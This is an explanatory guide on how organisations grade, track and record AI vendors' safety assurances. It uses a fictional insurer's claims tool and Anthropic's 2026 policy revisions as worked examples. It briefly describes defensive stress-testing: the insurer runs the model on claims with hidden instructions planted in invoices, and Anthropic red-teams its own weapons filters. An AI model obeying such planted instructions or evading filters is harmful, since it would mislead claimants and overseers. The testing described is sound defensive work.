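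| Agent testing: "We test each model for unwanted behaviour as an agent before release." | 2 | 2 | The system card gives results for this version |
| Incident notice: "We notify our direct customers of serious model faults." | 3 | 0 | The insurer is the cloud company's customer |
| Data retention: "The platform deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days." | 3 | 3 | It is in the contract, and an auditor tested the deletions |

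Model security gets a low relevance grade because a thief who copied the weights wouldn't get the claim files. Agent testing gets a 2 because the model can look up policies but can't send anything or pay anyone. If the insurer later let the model make payments, the grade would rise to 3.

The incident statement may be true, but the developer has promised to tell its direct customers, and the insurer isn't one. The cloud company's contract covers outages and data breaches on its own platform and doesn't mention faults in the model. If the developer found that a recent update made the model misread policy exclusions, it would tell the cloud company, which would have no duty to tell the insurer.

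### From grades to a decision

Before grading anything, the insurer set a rule that every statement with a relevance of 3 needs an evidence grade of at least 2. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder for a manager who wants the tool to argue that a particular gap doesn't matter. Incident notice fails the rule, so the insurer can't approve the use yet.

DORA gives the insurer some help in negotiating, because the contract for an important function must oblige the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed. A cloud company could read this as covering outages but not a model that runs normally but drafts wrong refusals. The insurer therefore asks for an amendment that names the model and requires the cloud company to forward the developer's fault notices within one business day. A signed amendment would raise the evidence grade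 to 2.

The system card also leaves a smaller gap in agent testing, because its tests mostly involved writing software. A developer's measurements may not match what a deployer needs to know, a point that RockCyber, a security consultancy, attributes to NIST. The insurer fills the gap by running the model on 500 closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows, some with hidden instructions added to the invoices.

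The insurer needs a baseline to compare the results with. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, advises buyers to agree on one before launch and to control permissions, oversight and audit trails themselves. For its baseline, the insurer checks the handlers' original decisions on the same 500 claims. If the handlers made serious errors in 2% of cases, a model that made them in 1% would be an improvement, provided its errors aren't concentrated on one group of claimants.

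The insurer also adds controls that don't depend on any vendor. Handlers must record their own decision on a claim before they open a draft that refuses it. Each morning, the system reruns 40 of the closed claims and alerts the team if the outcomes change. The rerun could reveal a broad change in the model, but it would probably miss a rare fault and couldn't detect a leak, so the insurer still needs the notice clause.

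The chief risk officer approves the use for 12 months, on four conditions:

- The cloud company signs the notice amendment before the model sees a live claim.
- The use stays within home and motor claims of up to €10,000, and the model can't send letters or make payments.
- Handlers decide on refusals before they see the draft.
- The insurer keeps a copy of open claim files outside the cloud platform and rehearses a day of working without the model.

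If the cloud company refuses the amendment, the insurer could, instead of rejecting the tool, have handlers decide every claim and use the model only to write the letters explaining their decisions. A model fault would then be more likely to produce a badly worded letter than a wrong refusal, so the relevance of incident notice would fall to 2. The insurer would save less time, but it would no longer need the amendment.

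The approval also lists what will reopen it before the 12 months are up: a new model version, a change in the retention terms, a serious incident at any of the three suppliers, or a proposal to raise the €10,000 limit. The insurer adds another trigger, a week in which handlers correct more than 5% of drafts. A change to the insurer's own setup also counts, such as connecting the model to old claims so it can search them. NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, as listed in myctrl.tools' *Manage 3*, includes reassessing a model's risks after further training it or connecting it to a store of documents.

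### Should the grades become one score?

Many companies would combine these grades into a single vendor score, which could hide the incident gap. Suppose the insurer's pass mark is 55%, and a rival platform offers another developer's model with weaker but more even evidence. To get each weighted total, the insurer multiplies each evidence grade by its relevance and adds the results.

| Statement | Relevance | Evidence, chosen platform | Evidence, rival platform |
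|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Incident notice | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Data retention | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Simple total | | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Weighted total | | 16 of 27 (59%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |

The chosen platform passes on the unweighted total and the rival fails, but only the rival meets the insurer's rule as it stands. Weighting the scores narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

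Adding the grades is misleading because, in this assessment, a strength in one area doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Excellent protection of the model weights won't help the insurer find out that the model has started refusing valid claims. Longer questionnaires make the problem worse, because with 30 equally weighted statements, a zero on one lowers the total by only about three percentage points. The percentages also look more precise than they are, since the grades only rank the evidence and a 2 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 1.

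There is still a good case for scoring. A team of two with 300 vendors can't read every file closely and has to decide which to examine first. Scores let the team compare this year's result with last year's, and two reviewers who disagree can see which grade they disagree about. A confident written judgment without grades can also hide a fatal gap. The Federal Reserve guidance notes that some banks assign each supplier a risk level, and it lets each bank choose its own method as long as the method is sound. But that level is meant to determine how much oversight the supplier gets.

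The insurer can therefore use a total to prioritize its reviews and a minimum grade to decide on approval. Its reports to the board should show the total next to the lowest evidence grade among the most relevant statements. For the chosen platform, that would be "59%, lowest grade 0", which should prompt a question from the board. Similarly, the length of FS-ISAC's questionnaire depends on the highest risk score, not the sum.

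### When the buyer is small

The insurer could ask its cloud company for an amendment, but a three-person insurance broker that pays for an AI subscription by credit card probably can't get a reply from the developer.

The 2023 banking guidance has sensible advice for a buyer in this position, even one that isn't a bank. The buyer should write down what it couldn't find out and consider what risk that creates. It can then look for other information, add its own controls, choose another supplier or do the work itself. If it can't negotiate the contract, it has to decide whether the standard terms still meet its needs and whether it can accept the remaining risk.

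The broker will usually achieve more by limiting how it uses the tool than by sending a questionnaire. If it wants the tool only to summarise insurers' policy documents, it can keep clients' names and medical details out of the tool, so the retention terms matter much less. It can also check 50 summaries against the originals in a day or two, and read the developer's public documents as easily as a large bank can.

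Small buyers can also share the work. The guidance lets banks collaborate on due diligence and, in some circumstances, negotiate as a group, though each bank must still judge the results against its own use. DORA lets the smallest financial firms agree with a supplier that an independent third party will exercise their audit rights. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wants to set up a body that would help certify whether banks' suppliers meet the regulators' guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). This could save small banks a lot of repeated work, though the new certificate, like the existing ones, would probably reveal little about the model itself.

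### When the reseller can't answer

Large customers have trouble getting answers too. US regulators said in September that core providers, which run banks' main account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). EU lawmakers acknowledged in DORA's recitals that financial firms often struggle to enforce audit rights even when their contracts include them. A company that resells access to someone else's model may have a better reason for not answering, because it may not know the answer.

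Still, a reseller should be able to answer questions about its own service. The hospital can expect the maker of its transcription tool to know:

- which model and version the tool uses;
- where it stores recordings and prompts, and for how long;
- whether it receives the developer's notices and will forward them;
- what it would do if the developer withdrew the model.

The hospital should be more concerned if the toolmaker doesn't know one of these than if it can't explain how the developer protects its model weights or tests for dangerous abilities. Once the hospital knows the model's name, it can look for that information in the developer's documents. It should then check whether each statement covers customers who reach the model through another company, since the insurer's incident notice failed on this point.

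A reseller may also answer by copying the developer's claims into its own questionnaire. This adds no evidence, so the hospital should grade the copied claim the same as the original, or lower if the reseller has changed the model's settings. The hospital can instead ask for the reseller's own assessment of the developer. A reseller that has done one can usually share at least a summary.

If the toolmaker won't name the model, the hospital can't find the right system card or learn when the model changes. The hospital might still accept the tool for typing up staff meetings, where a mistake is easy to correct, but shouldn't use it for patients' notes.

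## How can a customer notice that a vendor's policy has changed?

The insurer's approval lists events that will reopen it, but someone has to notice when one happens. The standard contracts don't require a developer to tell customers about a new version of its safety policy, so customers have to check for new versions themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good main example because the company issued five versions in 2026 and published a record of the changes.

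### Five versions in under five months

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons; revised rules on analysing single models between risk reports |
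| 3.4 | July 8 | Research threshold revised again; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

A customer that reviews its vendors every January would have missed all five changes. By January 2027, its file would still describe a policy that Anthropic had replaced eleven months earlier.

Anthropic makes changes to its policy fairly easy to trace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a change log. SB 53, by comparison, gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to the framework it requires. Anthropic's policy page also has redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but a copy of the page last updated on May 26 had none for 3.0, the version that changed most.

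A change log is still the vendor's own summary, and a vendor's summaries of the same update can differ. On its policy page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates that didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the log inside the policy document, it listed a third subject, how the company uses internal feedback on risk reports, and acknowledged that the new definition of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

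That definition changed twice in 2026. In February, the threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic specified that "progress" meant gains in AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. In the current text's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). A customer who records that a model is "below Anthropic's research threshold" therefore needs to add the policy's version number.

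The date on a policy page can change even when the policy doesn't. Anthropic last updated its page on December 2, but the newest version listed there is still 3.4. The file also has the same 40-character name as the one Zinner linked to in November, so the policy text almost certainly stayed the same. Anthropic may have changed a notice or another document on the page. In March, for example, it posted new rules there on how employees can report breaches, without issuing a new version of the policy. A customer who saved the page in November can compare that copy with the current page to see what changed. Anyone else can ask Anthropic or look for an older copy in the Internet Archive.

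### What the February rewrite changed

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a customer had to look for each old promise's counterpart in the new policy. The table compares the two versions on the main subjects, based largely on GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate | Removed |
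| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | Goals for the company; the written case is only a recommendation |
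| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Staff reports of breaches; yearly outside check of procedures | Required | Kept |
| Risk reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Added |

The most important change was that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop work if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits this sentence.

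The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 widened the exception to let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A customer who had read the footnote would have known 16 months before the rewrite that Anthropic's promise depended on its competitors.

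Some removals are easy to miss. GovAI points out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, from version 3.0 of its policy without explaining why. Anthropic didn't mention these removals in its announcement, and its change log only describes the new version as a "comprehensive rewrite". A bank that had cited the policy as evidence on cyberattacks would have had to search the new text for "cyber" to find the gap.

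### The arguments over the rewrite

Anthropic mainly argued that a developer that stops alone can leave the field to less careful ones. Its announcement also gave reasons from two and a half years of using the policy. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to produce clear moments when it could tell governments and competitors that a danger had arrived, but its models approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

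Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved more slowly than it expected. Some of the later safeguards were probably more than any single company could achieve. RAND's highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic quotes. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

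Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a longer account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had hoped that governments willing to regulate would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum. Without that willingness, he thought, the voluntary practices might be the best available. He also acknowledges, in a passage GovAI quotes, that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from implied commitments to pause.

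Critics objected mainly to the broken trust. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI reports a related complaint that Anthropic had let the promise look more binding than it was, and agrees that the company failed to correct that impression. The escape clause is only a partial defence, since Anthropic put the promise at the front of the document and the exception in a footnote.

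The two GovAI analysts, writing in a personal capacity, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

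They still had serious concerns. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals.

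Customers can plan more easily around an honest weaker promise than a strong one that the developer might not keep. The existing protections also stayed in place, so the service was no less protected on February 25 than it had been two days earlier. But any customer who had recorded that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short now had a false statement on file. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, although the policy had not required it to pause. It announced the decision in an essay by its chief executive, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported.

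### A threshold decision in a securities filing

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the research threshold. It disclosed the decision in an amended filing for its share sale, so watching the policy page wouldn't have been enough for a customer to notice.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. The company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2 and a second amendment on November 10. Zinner compared the wording of all three with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9.

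| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had missed an acceleration before; it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| November 9 | System card | It didn't consider that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
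| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The system card and the second amendment can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other, because the card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the company's research as a whole. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. A customer who read only the card on November 9 could have recorded that Anthropic was below its threshold, and that record would have been misleading a day later.

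The second amendment also left out the sentence about not having designated any current model. An amended filing doesn't usually mark such deletions, so a reader has to compare it with the previous filing to find them.

By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in each risk report but sets no general deadline for announcing that the company has met one. Anthropic's duties to investors give it a stronger reason to announce this promptly.

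News coverage was uneven. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentioned the new safety text in the first amendment but led with the company's finances. 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, led with the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates research and development. It also reported that Anthropic was considering changes to its policies to preserve human control as AI does more of the research. A customer who read that on November 3 had early warning that another revision might be coming.

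The decision didn't immediately change any safeguard that customers use. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The decision may still affect outside scrutiny, because crossing the threshold can trigger an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic based the decision on future models, so it isn't clear whether any current model meets the threshold. However, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by July 15. A customer who cares about outside review should ask Anthropic whether the review requirement will apply to its next risk report.

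Customers can read filings for free on EDGAR, the SEC's database. A prospectus runs to hundreds of pages, so it is quicker to search each version for the name of the safety policy and compare the paragraphs around it. The information in the October filing "is not complete and may be changed", according to its cover, so a customer should note which version it used.

### OpenAI's new Model Spec and old framework

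On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

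A text comparison of the old and new versions would mark changes almost everywhere, including passages that OpenAI had only moved, and it wouldn't show how a particular model behaves. Under the new text, a model should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. "Ordinarily" allows exceptions, which could matter to a retailer that relies on strict instructions to stop its chatbot from offering refunds. The retailer should rerun its own tests and compare the results with earlier ones, especially if it moves to a new model.

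OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, is still at version 2, from April 2025, although the company announced in August that it would revise the framework. In the meantime, OpenAI has used a system card to publish its reading of an ambiguous clause, and has placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. An alert on the framework's web page would have missed both. An OpenAI customer therefore needs to read the company's system cards and safety announcements as well as the policy.

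### Which pages to watch

Important changes can also appear in documents that a safety team might not think to read. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, in a product changelog, announced new limits on using its models to find ways to break widely used cryptography. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate the usage policy, so the change affects what customers may do under their contracts. A bank whose security team tests encryption could have some of its work blocked, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't changed.

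Text can also disappear from a page because the vendor has met a goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or significantly modified. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic completed this goal on October 6, nearly three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on October 19. A customer who compared only the old and new versions of the roadmap might have thought that Anthropic had abandoned the goal.

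The table gives a reasonable starting list for a customer that depends heavily on one developer. The frequencies are suggestions.

| Where to look | Example from 2026 | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy page and change log | Five versions of Anthropic's policy | Monthly |
| Roadmap or list of goals | A completed goal removed in October | Every three months |
| System cards and risk reports | OpenAI's reading of an unclear clause | With each new model or report |
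| Usage policy and product changelog | New limits on code-breaking work | Monthly |
| Contract terms and data-retention pages | Anthropic's 30-day retention rule | Automatic alert, read the same day |
| Securities filings | Anthropic's research threshold | With each new filing |
| Newsroom and executives' essays | Anthropic's release pause | News alert |

Contract terms need the most frequent checks because the customer may have little time to act on a change. OpenAI's agreement gives customers five business days to leave after some updates, so a monthly check could easily come too late.

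Customers with less time can read the vendor's periodic reports. The introduction to Anthropic's August risk report has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. A small insurance broker that relied on these reports would get a summary about twice a year, but might learn of a change months after it took effect.

The hospital also has to watch the company that makes its transcription tool, which might switch models or change its own terms. The simplest approach is to subscribe to the company's notices and ask it every three months whether the model, its version or the retention period has changed.

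### Saving and comparing copies

A customer should save its own copy of each document it relies on, with the date and web address. Vendors often keep old versions online, but can move or remove them, and may not keep old copies of ordinary web pages.

The file name should include the vendor, the document, the version and the date of the copy. The customer can also record a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash, so an auditor can later recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one to check that nobody has altered the copy. SHA-256 is a common standard for this, and most computers can calculate it with a built-in command.

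AI for Less Suffering, a small public research site, has such an entry for Anthropic's policy page. It records the web address, the publication date of April 2, the exact time the page was copied on April 19, the program that copied it, and the beginning of a SHA-256 hash. It also includes a note that the page is good evidence of what Anthropic commits to but weaker evidence of whether those commitments bind the company in practice.

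A hash doesn't prove that the file came from the vendor, and someone who can edit both the file and the recorded hash can replace them together. Emailing the hash to the auditor on the day the customer saves the copy makes this harder. Hashes work better for PDFs than for web pages, because a new menu or date changes a page's hash even if the policy text is the same.

When a hash or a page date changes, the customer needs to find out what is different. If the vendor provides a redline, the customer should start with it, then run an independent comparison in a word processor. Moved paragraphs often show up as one deletion and one addition, so a long list of changes may contain few real ones. It is most useful to search for the clauses that the customer's approval cites. A change from "will" to "aim to", or the removal of a clause, needs a decision.

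One named person should check for changes, with a deputy for holidays, because a shared mailbox full of alerts is easy to ignore. The insurer could give that person five working days to sort each change, and give the manager who owns the approval another 15 to decide on anything material. Any shorter deadline in the contract should apply instead. The person checking should also record the checks that found nothing, so the insurer can later show that it was looking.

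### The limits of trackers and news reports

Independent trackers, such as METR's index and ConductAtlas, are a useful second way to notice changes. Analysts can also explain a change better than the vendor's summary does, as GovAI did with version 3.0. But a customer should read the original document before updating its file based on any of these sources.

In October 2026, one article presented version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy as new. That version dated from May 2025, and Anthropic had replaced it in February 2026. A customer who relied on the article could have put the promise to pause back into its file eight months after Anthropic dropped it.

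A news report can also misstate a policy's wording even when it gets the date of the change right. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be "certain that AI would be safe". The old policy set a lower standard, requiring measures that kept risks below acceptable levels, and it included the footnote about competitors. A customer who relied only on this article would have thought they had lost a much stronger promise than the one Anthropic had made.

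Even good analyses of a policy can change after publication. GovAI updated its article on March 17 to add Anthropic's commitment to try to match competitors' better safeguards, so copies saved before then omit this addition to the policy.

### Sorting the changes

Most changes don't justify a new review. A customer can sort them into three classes. An editorial change alters the wording but not the vendor's promises. A relevant change alters something that the customer's file mentions or relies on, but wouldn't affect the decision to use the vendor. A material change could affect that decision.

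Suppose a bank chose Claude in 2025 partly because of the promise to pause, and its file also mentions the research threshold. It could sort three of Anthropic's 2026 edits like this:

| Edit | Class | Reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Editorial | Anthropic was already free to do so | Save the new version |
| Version 3.4 specifies that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the research threshold | Relevant | The bank's note on the threshold now means something different | Correct the note |
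| Version 3.0 drops the implied promise to pause | Material | The bank gave this promise as a reason for its choice | Reopen the approval |

Another customer could sort the same edits differently. The end of the promise to pause probably isn't material to a shop that uses Claude to draft marketing copy, because the promise played no part in the shop's choice of vendor.

A customer can't rely on the vendor's own label to tell whether a change matters. Anthropic called version 2.2 of its policy a "minor revision" because it changed only a footnote. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders from the main security standard, which had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic argued that the dangers covered by the standard came mostly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be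 able to steal a model. That is a reasonable argument about weapons, but the change would have been material to a customer that had approved Anthropic because of its protection against rogue employees.

A reader who compares each version only with the previous one may class every edit as editorial or relevant, while small changes add up to a policy far from the one the customer approved. At least once a year, the reader should compare the current text with the version in the original approval. For a customer that approved Anthropic in 2025, that means comparing version 3.4 with version 2.2 rather than 3.3.

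## What should governance records say about a vendor's safety assurances?

A customer can compare a vendor's current policy with the one it approved only if it recorded which version it approved and why that version mattered. An entry such as "Vendor has a robust safety framework (reviewed 2025)" includes neither the version nor the reason.

An assurance is a statement, by the vendor or a third party, that something is safe or controlled. The record of an assurance should show who made the claim, in which document and version, on what date and with what evidence, as well as what the customer did about the risks the claim left open. An auditor or a new manager may need to rely on this record years after the people who approved the vendor have left.

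### The fields of a record

Each assurance that the decision depends on needs its own entry, with ten fields:

1. The exact claim, word for word.
2. The source, meaning who made the claim, in which document, version and clause, on what date, and where the customer keeps its saved copy.
3. The kind of statement: a firm commitment, a conditional commitment, a goal, a recommendation or a description.
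4. The model version and access route that the claim covers.
5. The evidence grade and the reason for it.
6. The legal or contractual force, meaning who could enforce the claim and how.
7. The remaining risk to the customer's own use.
8. The customer's own controls.
9. The owner.
10. The events and the date that will trigger a review.

Governance records should quote the vendor's own words, because paraphrasing tends to make claims stronger. For example, Google DeepMind "aims" to tell the authorities about certain serious risks, but a manager could easily shorten this to "Google warns governments about dangerous models". If the claim came in an email or a call, the source field should give the person's name and job, since a salesperson may know little about the model's safety tests.

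"Not stated" is an acceptable entry for the access route, and better than a guess. The gap in Anthropic's weapons filters affected the platforms its contractors used, and a customer that hasn't recorded its access route can't easily tell whether a problem like that affects it. For legal force, the accurate entry is often "none that we can use". Even for a promise in a compliance framework, it may be "California can seek a penalty, but we can't sue under SB 53".

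The entry for remaining risk should describe a harm to the customer or the people it serves. "We could refuse valid claims for several days before hearing of a fault" is much more useful to a later reader than "residual risk: medium". The controls field should list only controls that are already running. A control the customer plans to add by March is a goal, just as it would be in a vendor's framework.

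The owner should be a named person who can stop the use. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The article recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what makes them step in, whom they alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A checklist from ISACA (2025), a professional body for IT auditors, also covers whether the customer regularly reassesses the vendor, so the last field needs a date as well as a list of events.

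### A complete entry

The fictional Dublin insurer would keep four entries for its claims-drafting tool. This one covers incident notice, the statement that first received an evidence grade of 0. The names, dates and document details are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "We notify our direct customers of serious model faults." |
| Source and saved copy | The developer's safety framework, version 2.1, clause 7.3, published March 3, 2026. We saved a copy on October 12, 2026 (file CL-07, with hash). |
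| Kind of statement | Description of present practice ("notify", not "will notify"). The developer decides which faults are serious. |
| Version and access route | The framework covers Model 4.2, which we use. The claim covers direct customers only, and we buy through the cloud platform. |
| Evidence grade | October 14, 2026: 0, because the claim doesn't cover us. November 9, 2026: 2, because the cloud company signed a duty to forward the notices. |
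| Legal or contractual force | The developer's claim gives us no rights. Amendment 1 to the cloud contract requires the cloud company to forward fault notices within one business day. |
| Remaining risk | The developer may miss a fault or decide that it isn't serious. Each working day of delay could affect about 200 draft letters. |
| Our controls | Handlers record their own decision before opening a draft refusal. The system reruns 40 closed claims each morning. Both controls have run since November 16, 2026, the day of the first live claim. |
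| Owner | Aoife Byrne, head of claims, who can suspend the tool at once. Deputy: Mark Nolan. |
| Review trigger | A new model version, a change in the retention terms, a serious incident at any of the three suppliers, a change to our own setup, a proposal to raise the €10,000 limit, or a week in which handlers correct more than 5% of drafts. Otherwise, October 14, 2027. |

The insurer kept the grade of 0 on record when it added the 2, so an auditor can see that it found the gap and kept the tool away from live claims until the amendment was in place. The 2 applies to the cloud company's contractual duty, because the developer's own statement still doesn't cover the insurer.

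Entries like this take time, so the insurer shouldn't write one for every sentence in the developer's framework. It can also ask vendors to do some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists wants US states to require a fact sheet from AI vendors before awarding or renewing a contract. A private customer could ask for a similar sheet to get the vendor's claims in one dated document.

### Misleading sentences and better ones

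Most bad entries start from something true, but the writer then drops a date, widens the claim or treats one organisation's opinion as fact. The replacement entries below use events up to early December 2026.

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "The vendor guarantees the model is safe." | "In August 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be low. It doesn't guarantee the model, and its standard terms provide the service 'as is'." |
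| "Anthropic will stop development if its safeguards fall short." | "Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy implied this when we approved the vendor in 2025. Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. Version 3.4 requires it to delay only in limited situations that depend on its competitors." |
| "The tool has ISO 42001 certification, so an outside body has tested the AI." | "Example Ltd holds an ISO 42001 certificate for how it manages its transcription service. The certifier didn't have to test the model." |
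| "The UK government has approved the model." | "The UK's AI Security Institute has tested some of Anthropic's models. It doesn't approve models for sale, and we don't know whether it tested our version." |
| "OpenAI broke California's AI safety law." | "The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI denies this. We have found no official decision." |

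The last misleading sentence is unfair to the vendor, which is as much a mistake as being too generous.

The accurate versions are longer, and a manager who has to fit them into a small box may object. A short entry can still be accurate if it claims less, such as "Developer reports low risk; no guarantee."

### The same facts for different readers

The insurer's full entry belongs in the audit file, but readers of other documents need less detail. The table shows how the insurer could describe incident notice in four internal and external documents. The insurer shouldn't mention the vendor's assurance in the fifth, a public statement.

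| Document | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Risk register | "A model fault could lead us to refuse valid claims before we hear of it. Controls: handlers decide first on refusals; 40 test claims each morning. Owner: head of claims." |
| Board paper, October 2026 | "Evidence score 59%, lowest grade 0: nobody has to tell us about model faults. We recommend approval for 12 months, with no live claims until the cloud company agrees to forward the developer's notices." |
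| Audit file | "The grade rose from 0 to 2 on November 9, 2026, when the cloud company signed Amendment 1. Signed copy, saved framework and test log attached." |
| Answer to a customer's questionnaire | "Our cloud supplier must forward the developer's notices of serious model faults within one business day. We haven't verified how the developer finds faults." |
| Public statement | "We use AI to help draft letters about some home and motor claims. A claims handler approves each letter." |

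The risk register starts with the harm because its readers want to know what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. The board paper leads with the worst gap and the condition for approval because the board has to make a decision. An auditor needs to be able to check each fact without asking whoever recorded it.

The insurer writes the questionnaire answer for another business, perhaps a property company whose buildings it insures. The insurer describes a duty it can prove and admits what it hasn't checked. If it wrote "Our AI suppliers meet the highest safety standards" instead, it would be vouching for companies whose work it can't see.

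The public statement covers only what the insurer does itself and can show from its own records. It is also a promise to policyholders, so if handlers begin approving letters in batches without reading them, the insurer will have to change that practice or revise the statement on its website.

### When a vendor's claim becomes the customer's own

A company that repeats a vendor's claim in its own marketing can be liable for it, even if the vendor's statement was accurate. The FTC's case against Workado is an example.

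Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't built, trained or tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

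Workado took its figure from the students' published results for academic text, but its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students also tested non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. The FTC called this barely better than a coin toss.

The students hadn't misled anyone, since they had published the poor results along with the good ones. Workado took a figure for one use and advertised it for another. The insurer could make the same mistake if the developer's system card reported 97% accuracy on scanned invoices and the insurer then advertised "97% accurate claims decisions".

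Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. A dated entry with a saved copy of the test results would largely meet the duty to keep evidence, and reading those results would have revealed the problem.

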